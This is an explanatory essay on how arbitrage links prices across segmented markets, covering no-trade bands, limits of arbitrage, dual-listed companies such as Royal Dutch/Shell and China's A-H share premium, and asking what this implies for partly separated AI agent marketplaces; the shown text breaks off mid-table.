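# How arbitrage links prices across separated markets, and what this means for AI agent sandboxes

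## Arbitrage, separated markets and AI agent sandboxes

Arbitrage is the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or an equivalent, where it is expensive. The buying by these traders, called arbitrageurs, raises the low price and their selling lowers the high one, so the two prices move towards each other. This can happen even between segmented markets, meaning markets for the same or equivalent things between which buyers, sellers or money cannot move freely. Companies and researchers have begun to build markets in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks and make purchases on someone's behalf) trade with one another. If such a market is partly separated from the human economy, do its prices move independently, or do they follow prices outside? And can problems inside it spread outside through prices?

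### An hour of computing at two prices

Suppose an hour of computing costs 2.00 dollars on the ordinary market, and AI agents also trade hours among themselves in a separate market. Moving an hour between the two markets costs 5%, or about 10 cents, in either direction. If the inside price rises to 2.20, a trader can buy an hour outside for 2.00, pay 10 cents to bring it in, and sell it for a profit of 10 cents. As traders bring in more hours, the inside price falls to about 2.10, where the trade is no longer profitable. If the inside price falls to 1.80, traders buy inside, pay the charge and sell outside until the inside price rises to about 1.90 (or nearer 1.905 if the 5% applies to the inside purchase price). Between 1.90 and 2.10, nobody gains by moving hours, so the inside price can change for reasons unrelated to the outside market.

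The 5% in this example is the wedge, which is the total cost of moving one unit of value across a market boundary, including fees and taxes, as a share of the unit's price. The range from 1.90 to 2.10 is the no-trade band, where the price gap is too small to cover the wedge and the two prices can move independently. An inside price of 2.10 is at a 5% premium to the outside price, and an inside price of 1.90 is at a 5% discount, or negative premium.

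Pass-through is the share of a price change in one market that appears in the other. If the outside price rises from 2.00 to 2.05, the band shifts up to roughly 1.95 to 2.15. An inside price of 2.00 still lies within it, so nobody trades and pass-through is zero. If the outside price rises to 2.40 instead, the band runs from 2.28 to 2.52, and traders carry hours out until the inside price reaches 2.28. The inside price has then risen 28 cents on an outside rise of 40, a pass-through of 70%. Had it started at 1.90, the bottom of the old band, it would have risen 38 cents, and pass-through would have been 95%. The same wedge can therefore produce almost any pass-through, depending on the size of the shock and where in the band the inside price started.

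The relative size of the two markets also matters when a shock starts inside. Suppose the agents suddenly want far more computing. The inside price rises to 2.10 and stops there, because hours now flow in from outside, which adds to demand in the outside market. This will hardly move the outside price if the agents' market is a thousandth the size of the outside one. But if the agents' market is half the size, the outside price rises too, and so does the ceiling on the inside price.

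Real computing prices are less tidy than this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip used for AI work, stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. The advertised rate was 29% higher, with no apparent boundary between markets to explain the gap. Some of the gap may exist only because customers do not pay the advertised rate, so a difference between two price series is not necessarily a chance for arbitrage.

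### The law of one price and its band

The example illustrates the law of one price, under which identical things sell for the same price everywhere, allowing for the costs of moving them. Lamont and Thaler (2003) write in *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets* that an ounce of gold should cost the same in London as in Zurich, since otherwise gold would flow from one city to the other. They point out that nobody has to enforce this law, just as no city has to forbid people to litter the pavement with 100-dollar bills, because people pick the money up.

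They also describe a case where the law fails. Suppose Bayer aspirin and a shop's own brand are the same product, but Bayer costs twice as much because some customers wrongly think it is better. An arbitrageur could profit by buying the cheaper tablets and selling them in Bayer bottles, but trademark law forbids this. The arbitrageur could also try to sell Bayer short, by borrowing bottles, selling them now, and replacing them after the price falls. But there is no practical way to do this with aspirin, and no one knows when customers will change their minds. On this account, a violation lasts only if some buyers see a difference where none exists and an obstacle keeps better-informed traders from exploiting the price gap.

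A price gap inside the no-trade band needs neither. The idea of the band is old: the economist Eli Heckscher wrote in 1916 of "commodity points", the price differences at which shipping a good begins to pay. Obstfeld and Taylor (1997), in *Nonlinear Aspects of Goods-Market Arbitrage and Adjustment*, turned it into a statistical model. Write x for the percentage gap between two prices and c for the gap at which trade starts to pay. While x lies between −c and c, it follows a random walk, with no tendency to shrink. Once x exceeds c, arbitrage begins, and the expected change in each period is

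λ(x − c), with λ between −1 and 0.

The pull depends on the gap's distance from the edge of the band, so it falls to zero at the edge. With c at 5% and λ at −0.5, a gap of 15% shrinks on average to 10% in the next period, then to 7.5%, and continues toward 5% rather than zero. Anyone who defines successful arbitrage as equal prices will therefore conclude that it has failed even in markets where traders have made every profitable trade.

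Obstfeld and Taylor add that the band can be wider than freight and tariffs alone would make it. A trader who must first spend money they can't recover, such as on a foreign sales network, will wait until the gap looks large and lasting. In the computing example, a trader who had to write software and register for access before moving the first hour would not act on a gap of 6%, even though the boundary charge is only 5%.

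### Textbook arbitrage and the real kind

In textbooks, the arbitrageur buys and sells at the same moment, takes no risk, and needs no money, because the sale pays for the purchase. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argued that almost no real arbitrage works this way, and illustrated this with a very simple trade. Two futures contracts, one in London and one in Frankfurt, each promise delivery of German government bonds with a face value of 250,000 marks on the same date. The London contract trades at 240,000 marks and the Frankfurt contract at 245,000. The arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and must deposit 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. The arbitrageur does not receive the 5,000-mark difference immediately. If both prices promptly meet at 242,500, the arbitrageur collects 2,500 marks from each exchange and gets the deposit back.

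But suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000. The Frankfurt exchange now demands another 5,000 marks. The trade has become more attractive, but the arbitrageur is losing money on it. An arbitrageur with enough capital pays, waits and still profits. One without it has to close the position at a loss, and buying the Frankfurt contract to do so pushes its price up further. This can happen even if the two contracts are identical, as Shleifer and Vishny assume, though the actual London and Frankfurt contracts were not.

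The limits to arbitrage are the obstacles that stop arbitrageurs from closing a price gap. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) sorts them into risk, short-selling costs, limits on borrowing, and a shortage of the arbitrageur's own capital.

How much these limits matter depends on whether the arbitrageur can turn the cheaper asset into the more expensive one. Assets are fungible if they can be exchanged one for one, so that a unit bought in one market can be delivered in the other. Lamont and Thaler's example is the American Depositary Receipt, which trades in the United States and is a claim on a foreign share that an American financial institution holds in trust. If the receipt costs more than the share, a bank can buy shares in the home market, create new receipts and sell them for an instant profit, so the two prices seldom differ much. Royal Dutch and Shell shares were equivalent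 but not fungible. Under a 1907 agreement the two companies split all their cash flows 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch's share capital should have been worth one and a half times Shell's, but no holder could exchange one company's shares for the other's. An arbitrageur who bought the relatively cheap shares had to wait for other investors to change their valuations.

Fungibility can also depend on the law. The Indian technology company Infosys had American receipts too, but official barriers kept Americans from buying the shares in Bombay, so American arbitrageurs could not create new receipts. On 7 March 2000 the receipts traded 136% above the Bombay shares.

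### Sandbox economies

The vocabulary for separated agent markets comes largely from a group at Google DeepMind. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025) proposed the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. From here on, "agent sandbox" means a sandbox economy that is partly separate from the human economy. Its permeability is how much changes inside it can affect the outside, and vice versa.

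Tomašev and colleagues classify sandboxes by their origin and their boundary. People may build a sandbox intentionally, for example to experiment safely, or it may emerge because a great many people start using agents that happen to deal with each other. The boundary can be permeable or impermeable, and any combination of origin and boundary is possible. A sandbox that is both emergent and fully permeable is barely a sandbox, since it amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading roughly there by default. They regard permeability as something designers can control, but also as a collective property that no single actor sets. A firm that keeps its own agents inside cannot stop another firm from running a boundary-crossing agent, one allowed or able to trade both inside the sandbox and in outside markets.

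Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents work for people and have to deal with ordinary businesses, which take ordinary money. The claim is hard to dispute as a statement about economic value, but it is in slight tension with their own suggestion that agents meant for high-risk sectors might first be tested in an impermeable sandbox. A sealed market is also clearly of some use to researchers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes one, a simulation that used AI agents as both buyers and sellers in its experiments.

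Other agent markets already let more through:

- For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company that makes the Claude models had agents haggle over its employees' belongings in the office messaging system, after which the owners met to exchange the items. There were 69 participants with budgets of 100 dollars each in gift cards, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*.
- Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a tighter version with books from six offices. The researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which nobody could do with a market that had outside customers.
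- The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a commercial marketplace on 30 June 2026 in which agents hire one another. As PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) describes it, the marketplace builds on technology that lets agents pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. An agent paid there earns money that people outside also use.

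The case for some insulation rests on the risk of contagion. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices which researchers have blamed on automated trading, and warn that a similar crash in a permeable sandbox could spread to the real economy. A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes a "leakage problem": an agent market is valuable because it can affect the world, but every channel through which it does so could also carry harm. The paper proposes a permeable sandbox in which operators define, monitor and gate each channel. Such gates are better suited to blocking a stolen file or a malicious instruction than to stopping price changes from spreading. In the computing example, each trade is an ordinary purchase, so an inspector who checked the trades one at a time would find nothing wrong.

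### Which links are at issue

Permeability in the DeepMind sense is broad and includes fraud against users and the loss of human jobs. The link through arbitrage is narrower. It requires something that people or agents can trade on both sides of the boundary, either a good, such as an hour of computing, or a credit, meaning a unit that agents use for payment. A good traded on both sides can also set the approximate value of a credit. Suppose agents pay in their own currency, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest as a layer of partial insulation. If an hour of computing costs 20 credits inside and 2.00 dollars outside, a credit is worth about 10 cents, give or take the wedge. Agents could also align the two markets without any trade by reading outside prices and quoting the same figures, but arbitrage would still work if they didn't.

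Existing markets allow a test of each part of this mechanism. Shares of dual-listed companies such as Royal Dutch and Shell show whether prices stay together when the claims are equivalent and the markets are open, but nobody can convert one claim into the other. Chinese companies whose shares trade both on the mainland (A shares) and in Hong Kong (H shares) show what happens when rules keep the two sets of investors apart, and what changes when the rules loosen. Bitcoin in South Korea shows what happens when a perfectly fungible asset crosses the border in minutes but the money to pay for it does not. Stablecoins show how firmly a price holds when some traders can create a token by paying its issuer the face value (minting) and return it for the same sum (redeeming). Prices of ordinary goods in different countries show how wide no-trade bands are and how fast larger gaps close. Game currencies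 are the closest existing equivalent of an agent credit, since companies create them for use inside a digital world and players sell them for real money anyway. Arbitrage bots provide evidence on whether faster, automated traders shrink the gaps or only compete for the same profits. Episodes in which arbitrageurs lost money in one market and had to sell in another test whether the traders who link prices also spread losses between markets. Taxes and conversion charges are wedges that governments and companies have imposed deliberately, and their effects help show whether a sandbox's designers could keep its prices separate by charging at the boundary.

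## Why shares of dual-listed companies drifted apart

A dual-listed company is a pair of companies that operate as one business. The two companies, incorporated in different countries, agree by contract to combine their activities and cash flows, but each keeps its own shareholders and stock exchange listing. The contract, called an equalisation agreement, fixes how the two sets of shareholders divide the dividends and what each would get in a liquidation. Bedi, Richards and Tennant (2003), in *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies*, contrast this with a cross-listing, where a single company lists its shares on a second exchange. Unlike cross-listed shares, which are usually fungible, the twin shares of a dual-listed company cannot be exchanged for each other.

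### A parity price for Royal Dutch

The 60:40 split fixes the value of the whole of Royal Dutch at 1.5 times that of Shell, but the right price for a single share also depends on how many shares each company has:

parity price of Royal Dutch = 1.5 × (number of Shell shares ÷ number of Royal Dutch shares) × price of Shell

Suppose Shell has 10 billion shares and Royal Dutch has 2 billion. A Royal Dutch share should then cost 7.5 times as much as a Shell share. If a Shell share costs the equivalent of 8 euros, parity for Royal Dutch is 60 euros, and a price of 66 euros is a 10% premium.

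Researchers usually report the log deviation, which is 100 × ln(actual price ÷ parity price), because swapping the two shares changes its sign but not its size. If the actual price is 66 euros and the parity price is 60, the log deviation is 9.5%, while the ordinary percentage gap is 10%. The two measures differ more when the gap is large. For example, a log deviation of −36% is a discount of about 30%.

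### How far apart the prices were

Together, *The seemingly anomalous price behavior of Royal Dutch/Shell and Unilever N.V./PLC* (Rosenthal and Young, 1990) and *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* (Froot and Dabora, 1998) found significant price gaps that lasted for years in three pairs of shares. The fullest study, *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009), collected daily prices for all 12 dual-listed companies that had existed for at least a year between 1980 and 2002. The six below give an idea of the range.

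| Pair | Data from | Average size of log deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Dutch/Shell | 1980 | 10.0% | −36.2% | 19.8% |
| Unilever NV/PLC | 1980 | 9.0% | −39.1% | 29.1% |
| Elsevier/Reed International | 1993 | 8.9% | −14.7% | 17.6% |
| Rio Tinto | 1995 | 4.1% | −16.4% | 11.3% |
| Zürich Allied/Allied Zürich | 1998 | 11.9% | 1.4% | 21.0% |
| BHP Billiton | 2001 | 7.1% | 1.1% | 18.5% |

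Each of the 12 pairs was more than 15% from parity at some point. But de Jong and colleagues cite a typical gap of under 1% for cross-listed shares.

Trading costs cannot account for this. With the commissions and spreads that de Jong and colleagues assumed, which they considered conservative, opening and closing the trade costs a total of less than 2% of the value of one side. Most of the gaps in the table are well outside a no-trade band that narrow. But a trader who cannot convert one share into the other also pays for as long as the position stays open. De Jong and colleagues put the cost of borrowing the expensive share at 2% a year, which would use up a 10% gap in five years.

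The gaps moved with the stock markets where the shares traded. Froot and Dabora found that a twin's relative price rose when the market on which it traded most heavily rose. De Jong and colleagues found the same tendency in all 12 pairs. On their estimates, a 1% rise in the Dutch market, with the British market and the exchange rate unchanged, raised Royal Dutch by about 0.35% relative to Shell, and a 1% rise in the British market lowered it by about 0.5%. Both shares were claims on the same business, so news about it should have moved them equally. Gaps at different companies also moved together. The correlation between the Royal Dutch/Shell gap and the Unilever gap was 0.86, although the two groups had little in common except that each had one Dutch parent and one British one.

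Seven of the pairs also traded in the United States, where both shares were priced in dollars during the same hours. The price gaps there were almost identical to those in the home markets, which suggests that differences in closing times and currencies explain little of the drift.

### Tax, votes and liquidity

The shares may never have been equivalent. An equalisation agreement does not adjust for tax, so an investor could keep more of a dividend from one parent than from the other. One parent's shares might also have carried more useful voting rights or been easier to sell. If so, part of each price gap reflected a real difference in value rather than a mispricing that arbitrageurs could correct.

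Froot and Dabora tested whether the gap came from how the parents used their dividend income and what they spent, voting rights, currency movements, the timing of dividends, or differences in tax between investors. Tax was the only one that could explain any of the facts, and it could not explain all of them. De Jong and colleagues reasoned that if tax mattered, the gap should jump on the day the two shares lose the right to the next dividend, since tax on that dividend then stops affecting the price. They examined 34 dates on which both shares of a pair lost this right, and found a significant change on only one. They also found no effect when Britain abolished its Advance Corporation Tax, although this should have lowered the price of the British shares relative to their twins.

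Their argument on votes and contracts is that companies rarely change their governance, yet the gaps changed constantly. In 10 of the 12 pairs, each share was at times the more expensive one. A fixed difference in rights cannot produce a 30% discount in one decade and a 20% premium in another, though it could explain a steady part of a gap. The gaps for BHP Billiton and Zürich never changed sign, and the volatility tests are less persuasive for those two.

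Most of these companies were very large, with liquid shares that investors could easily buy, sell and borrow. But Belgium had no organised market for borrowing shares, and Finnish transfer taxes made short selling expensive. These obstacles may have held back arbitrage in Fortis, Dexia and Merita/Nordbanken. Royal Dutch/Shell faced neither of them. De Jong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that investors doubted the equalisation agreements, though the lawyers and regulators who had examined the agreements found them effective.

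### What the trade would have earned

If the gaps were mistakes, traders should have made money from them. De Jong and colleagues simulated an American arbitrageur who buys the cheaper share and sells short the same dollar amount of the more expensive one when the log deviation passes 10%, then closes the position when the deviation falls to 5%. They deducted commissions, spreads and the cost of borrowing shares, and made the arbitrageur close part of the position whenever losses reduced the security deposit below the American minimum. They then varied how long the arbitrageur was willing to wait.

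| Longest wait | Completed trades | Trades that lost money | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 140 | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 57 | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 11 | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0 | 1.24% |

The last row overstates how well the strategy performed, because a position without a time limit closes only after the gap has narrowed, and the simulation left out positions still open when the data ended. In the other rows, the same trades were profitable about half the time with a one-month limit and usually profitable with a one-year limit.

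Waiting for prices to converge could still mean large interim losses and long holding periods. One of the Unilever trades opened on 7 January 1980, when the Dutch share was 10.2% below parity in log terms. The gap widened to 39.1% in August 1981, and the trade would have closed in May 1983 at a gap of 4.9%. Under a rule that opened trades at a 5% gap and closed them at 1%, the longest position lasted almost nine years.

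The strategy with a one-year limit earned 8.6% a year after adjustment for general market risk. Its annual volatility was about 31%, against 23% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That is surprisingly high for a position that holds equal amounts of two claims on the same business. Movements in the overall market explained almost none of the volatility, so nearly all of it came from the gaps between the paired shares' prices.

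### Noise-trader risk

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) offers a theory of why arbitrageurs hold back. Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information they believe is valuable. If they have pushed a price too low, an arbitrageur who buys faces noise-trader risk, the chance that they will become even more pessimistic and push the price lower. Arbitrageurs may ignore this risk if they can wait forever, but not if they might have to sell next month.

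Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, in every period. Anyone can create a unit of the first asset from one unit of goods, or turn it back, so its price stays at 1. The second asset exists in a fixed quantity and nobody can convert it. Investors buy when young and have to sell to the next generation when old. A fraction μ of them are noise traders, who misjudge the second asset's future price by a random amount ρₜ, with average ρ* and variance σ². The price of the second asset is

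pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The 1 is what the asset is worth. The next term is the effect of the noise traders' current mood, and the third is the effect of their average mood. The last is a discount that buyers demand because the next generation of noise traders may be more pessimistic. If half the investors are noise traders, r is 5% and their current error is 0.10 above its average, the price is almost 0.05 higher than it would otherwise be. The sophisticated investors know perfectly well that the two assets pay the same dividend. They do not bet enough to equalise the prices, because they too must sell at a price that depends on the next generation's mood.

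De Long and colleagues' result applies only imperfectly to dual-listed companies. They note that it requires noise traders' errors to affect the whole market. If the errors were confined to single, small assets, each arbitrageur could take small positions in many of them, the risks would largely cancel out, and the mispricing would disappear. The price gaps at dual-listed companies were mostly unrelated to the overall market, so something else must have kept diversified investors from closing them.

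### Investors who withdraw after losses

Shleifer and Vishny offer a possible explanation. In their account, a few specialists carry out most arbitrage with other people's money and cannot spread the risk over hundreds of unrelated trades. The gaps at Royal Dutch/Shell and Unilever were so closely correlated that even a fund trading both pairs was close to making one large bet. The specialists' investors do not understand the trades well enough to judge them, so they judge the fund by its returns. After a loss, they can't tell bad luck from incompetence, and some withdraw their money. This is reasonable, even though the wider gap has just made the trade more profitable.

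Suppose two twin shares should trade at the same price, but one trades at $110 and the other at $100. A fund with $25 million of capital buys a million of the cheaper shares and sells short a million of the more expensive ones. When the prices meet, at whatever level, the fund will make $10 on each pair, or $10 million in total. Its broker requires capital equal to 10% of the combined value of both positions, or $21 million, so the fund has $4 million to spare.

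In the first month the more expensive share rises to 120 and the other stays at 100. The fund has lost 10 million dollars and has 15 million left, but the broker now requires 22 million. The investors, who have lost 40% of their money, withdraw 5 million. With the remaining 10 million the fund can keep only about 455,000 pairs, so it closes the other 545,000 at a loss of 10 dollars each.

In the second month the two prices meet, as the fund expected. It gains 20 dollars on each remaining pair, a total of about 9.1 million, but having lost 10 million in the first month, it still ends 0.9 million down. If the investors had left their money in, the fund could have kept about 682,000 pairs and finished 3.6 million up.

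This example assumes that the fund's own trades do not move prices. Shleifer and Vishny's model drops that assumption. An asset is worth 1, and its price is 1 − S + F, where S is the noise traders' pessimism and F is the money that arbitrageurs invest. At first S is 0.3 and F is 0.2, so the price is 0.90. Then S rises to 0.4. For every 1% that the arbitrageurs lose, the funds they manage shrink by a%, and the new price depends on a:

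- If the arbitrageurs could replace everything they lost, the price would be 0.80.
- If they bear the loss and nobody withdraws (a = 1), it is 0.771.
- In Shleifer and Vishny's own example (a = 1.2), it is 0.764.
- If withdrawals are as large as the losses themselves (a = 2), it is 0.72, and the arbitrageurs have sold a quarter of their holding at the moment when it is cheapest.

In the published example, the withdrawals add less than one cent to the fall, and most of the fall comes from the noise traders and from capital already lost. Withdrawals have a large effect only if investors leave much faster, and Shleifer and Vishny assumed that speed, set by the parameter *a*, without measuring it. They also show that fear of a further fall can weaken arbitrage in advance. If the arbitrageurs put the chance of deeper pessimism at 50%, they hold back some cash from the start, and the first price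 is 0.874 instead of 0.90.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that few funds protect themselves by forbidding withdrawals for long periods, because this can trap investors with a bad manager. Even when investors can't yet leave, they say, lenders often demand repayment. They add that outsiders with fresh money can't quickly replace specialists who retreat, because arbitrageurs from other markets lack the necessary knowledge and reputation.

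### Long-Term Capital Management

According to Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management committed 2.3 billion dollars to the Royal Dutch/Shell trade in the summer of 1997. It bought Shell with half of the position and sold Royal Dutch short with the other half. Royal Dutch then stood 8% to 10% above parity. In 1998 the fund lost heavily on other positions and had to unwind this one, when the premium had grown to about 22%.

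That was almost the worst possible moment, because the highest log deviation that de Jong and colleagues recorded for the pair in nearly 23 years was 19.8%, which corresponds to a premium of 21.9%. On a position of $1.15 billion a side, a rise in the premium from 9% to 22% means a loss of roughly $140 million. Lowenstein puts the fund's total loss on pairs of shares at $286 million, more than half of it from Royal Dutch/Shell.

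The fund's losses came from elsewhere, and it sold what it held. This is not a pure case of Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism, because the fund's investors did not withdraw their money over losses on this trade. The effect on the Royal Dutch/Shell gap was similar, though, since a large buyer of the cheap share became a seller when the share was at its cheapest.

### Unification

The gaps closed reliably when the companies decided to replace both shares with one. Six of the pairs that de Jong and colleagues studied announced this between 1996 and 2000. At Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, the log deviation went from −9.2% to −0.1% in a single day. At Zürich it fell from 8.3% to 0.3% in two days. ABB's fell only from 12.3% to 5.6%, but the company had promised a special dividend to holders of one of the two shares, which would produce a gap in the same direction as the one that remained.

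De Jong and colleagues read this as evidence that uncertainty about timing had deterred arbitrageurs, since an announcement gave them an approximate date on which the two prices had to meet. That is plausible, but unification would also end any difference in tax treatment or voting rights between the two shares, so the jump alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The dividend dates remain the stronger evidence against the tax explanation. Bedi and colleagues also found that the combined share's sensitivity to the different national markets changed after unification, even though the business was the same. The change was in the direction we would expect if the place of trading influences the price, and differences in rights and taxes do not easily explain it.

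Royal Dutch and Shell announced their unification in October 2004 and completed it on 20 July 2005 (Shell, *Historical share prices pre-unification*). The gap between their share prices may already have been narrowing. Levy and Yagil (2005), in *The informational content of article publication*, found that after academics published studies of the mispricing, the two shares gradually came, over nine years, to move together as theory predicts. They concluded that traders had learned from the research. Evidence from one pair cannot separate the effect of the articles from that of other changes in those years, and traders did not apply the lesson everywhere. Brambles, an Anglo-Australian company that adopted the structure in 2001, was on average 11% from parity over its first 14 months.

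Unilever moved to a single parent company in November 2020 and BHP in January 2022. Rio Tinto kept its two sets of shares, and in 2025 its shareholders voted down a proposal to review the arrangement. Carnival, the cruise operator, announced in December 2025 that it planned to combine its New York and London shares into one.

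## China's A-H share premium

Unlike Royal Dutch and Shell, a Chinese company with A shares and H shares is a single company, so there is no equalisation agreement for investors to doubt. Its A shares trade in yuan in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and its H shares trade in Hong Kong dollars in Hong Kong. Both classes carry the same dividends and votes, but nobody can convert one into the other. China's capital controls also limit how much money residents can move abroad, an obstacle that Dutch and British shareholders did not face.

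*The A-H Premium and Implications for Global Investing in Chinese Stocks* (Carpenter, Whitelaw and Zou, 2017) counted more than 90 companies with both A and H shares. By 9 October 2026 there were 209, according to *“双向奔赴”成亮眼风景线 A+H板块年内扩至209家* (2026) in the financial daily 证券时报.

### Measuring the gap

The A-H premium compares the two share prices in the same currency:

premium = A price ÷ (H price × yuan per Hong Kong dollar) − 1

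On 1 December 2026, Bank of Communications closed at 8.90 yuan on the mainland and 8.85 Hong Kong dollars in Hong Kong, according to the financial website 中金在线's *智通AH统计|12月1日* (2026). A Hong Kong dollar was worth about 0.835 yuan, so the H share cost 7.39 yuan and the A share traded at a premium of about 20.4%. At the battery maker CATL, the A share closed at 220 yuan and the H share at 329 Hong Kong dollars, or 274.7 yuan. The A share was therefore at a discount of 19.9% to the H share, which means the H share cost 24.9% more than the A share. Chinese newspapers use both forms, which are easy to confuse.

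Premiums differ enormously between companies. The same table puts Northeast Electric's at 1,352%.

The usual summary measure is the Hang Seng Stock Connect China AH Premium Index, a weighted average over companies whose shares trade actively in both places. A reading of 100 means equal prices, and 126 means that A shares cost 26% more on average. The index shows a smaller premium than a simple average would, because the gaps are larger at small companies. *The AH Premium is NOT A Puzzle* (Feng, Wu and Yuan, 2026) weighted 107 companies equally and found an average premium of 78% between 2009 and 2018.

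The South China Morning Post's *China's stock market anomaly gets PBOC scholars' attention* reports that the index premium reached 49.4% in October 2020, an 11-year high. In 2026 the index fell to 113.56 in February, then recovered to 126.06 by 9 October. 金融界's *AH股溢价率扩大至33%！创近17个月新高，宁德时代港股溢价骤降过半* (2026) reports a premium of 33% on 28 October, the highest in nearly 17 months. These gaps are far wider than any no-trade band that commissions could create.

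### Investors with few alternatives

In most countries with segmented share markets, the class open to foreigners costs more. Feng and colleagues list Finland, Mexico and Thailand among the examples. Those governments restricted what foreigners could buy, so foreign investors competed for a limited supply. In China, A shares cost more than H shares, which Feng and colleagues attribute to controls on money leaving the country. Mainland savers who can't easily buy abroad put more of their money into A shares and less into H shares.

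Their model has one mainland and one foreign investor, who each divide their wealth between A shares, H shares and a safe bond that pays a return of r. The mainland investor pays an extra cost, τ, as a share of the price, to buy H shares. The ratio of the two prices is then

A price ÷ H price = [1 + τ(1 + r)/(2r)] × (A* ÷ H*)

where A* and H* are what the shares would cost without the barrier. If those are equal, r is 5% and τ is 1%, the premium is 10.5%. A 1% cost has such a large effect because investors in the model buy afresh each period, and so set the whole cost against a single period's return. Someone who paid it once and held the share for ten years would care much less. The formula explains the direction of the premium better than its size.

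Feng and colleagues also found that the premium tended to be lower when China's foreign reserves, or the quotas that let approved institutions invest abroad, were growing faster. They treat faster growth in either as a sign of looser controls, so the finding supports their account. But reserves also grow for reasons that have little to do with the rules on buying shares.

### Speculation, liquidity and information

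Individual investors own a relatively large part of the mainland market, while institutions dominate in Hong Kong. If the individuals buy in the hope of reselling quickly, they may bid A shares up beyond what the dividends justify. Consistent with such speculation, Feng and colleagues found higher premiums at companies with more volatile shares, and lower ones where institutions held more of the stock or dividends were larger.

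Turnover is harder to interpret. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Market Efficiency and the Heterogeneous Impact of Financial Liberalization*, followed 67 Shanghai-listed companies monthly from 2011 to May 2019. An increase of one in their turnover ratio, which averaged 2.0, was associated with a premium 1.7 percentage points higher in the same month. But heavy trading can mean either that speculators are active or that a share is easy to sell, which investors will pay more for, and both explanations predict a higher premium.

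Limits on short selling could prevent arbitrageurs from correcting the prices speculators set. Hong Kong has had organised short selling since 1994. The mainland introduced it only in 2010, with higher costs and fewer eligible shares, and the A share is normally the one an arbitrageur would want to short. Feng and colleagues' main result hardly changed when they added a measure of short selling to their analysis. However, they measured short sales of H shares, so their test is little help in estimating how much the gap would narrow if A shares were easier to short.

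Foreign investors may also know less about Chinese companies and so pay less for their shares. Premiums in Feng and colleagues' sample were higher at companies that were small, had few political connections, earned little abroad, or had few approved foreign institutions among their shareholders. These are plausible signs of poor information. But Feng and colleagues also use political connections and foreign revenue as signs that a company offers ways around the capital controls, so those two results fit both explanations.

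Brokers combine such factors to look for mispriced pairs. CITIC Securities' model uses industry, size, dividends, and differences in liquidity and volatility. CITIC estimates that these factors explained about 62% of the differences in premium between companies in a typical month from 2015 to 2022 (an average R² of 0.621), according to 金融界's *中信证券：AH两地上市公司数量或仍将快速提升 AH价差研究愈发重要* (2026). That may help a trader choose pairs, but it does not show what causes the differences.

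### Dividend tax, currencies and free float

Tax gives mainland investors another reason to prefer A shares. Feng and colleagues include taxes in τ but do not estimate their effect separately. Suppose an investor pays 20% tax on H-share dividends and none on A-share dividends, as is roughly true of a mainland individual who has held the A share for over a year. If dividends were the only source of value and every buyer were taxed this way, the A share would be worth 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the H share, because buyers would keep only 80% of each H dividend. Dividend tax could therefore account for a premium of up to roughly 25%, which is a large part of the index premium but very little of Northeast Electric's.

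Exchange-rate expectations are a less obvious possible explanation for the premium, because both shares are claims on the same profits and a fall in the yuan would reduce the Hong Kong dollar value of both. Expectations can affect the gap only if the two groups of investors respond differently and cannot move freely between the markets. According to *Hong Kong – Shanghai Connect / Hong Kong – Beijing Disconnect (?)* (2016), Fong, Wong and Yong found in 2008 that expectations of a stronger yuan raised A-share prices and had no significant effect on H shares. Feng and colleagues likewise found that premiums were lower when forward exchange rates pointed to a weaker yuan, which they attributed to investors buying H shares for protection.

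Currency movements seem to matter a great deal for changes in the average premium. *AH Premium Analysis*, a People's Bank of China working paper, attributes about 50% to 70% of the changes in the premium index between 2007 and 2019 to movements in the US dollar index, and roughly another 10% to expectations about the Chinese economy. These findings don't necessarily explain why the premium exists.

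The last possible explanation is free float, the number of shares available to trade. *Hong Kong – Shanghai Connect* suggests that A shares are expensive because they are scarce, and says almost all of these companies have issued more H shares than A shares. But the companies in Liu and Tang's sample had on average 2.9 times as many tradable A shares as H shares, and their A shares were still more expensive. Relative float had no statistically significant effect on the premium in Liu and Tang's estimates.

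### Stock Connect

Regulators announced Stock Connect, a trading link between Shanghai and Hong Kong, in April 2014, and it opened on 17 November. It let mainland investors with at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts buy eligible Hong Kong shares through their own brokers ("southbound" trading), and let investors in Hong Kong and overseas buy eligible Shanghai shares ("northbound"). A similar link with Shenzhen opened on 5 December 2016. Daily quotas, which regulators quadrupled in 2018, cap the flow in each direction.

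If barriers to buying cause the premium, Stock Connect should have reduced it. Researchers disagree about whether it did:

| Study | Sample | Estimated effect on the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fan | 55 companies, 2013–2015 | Significant fall |
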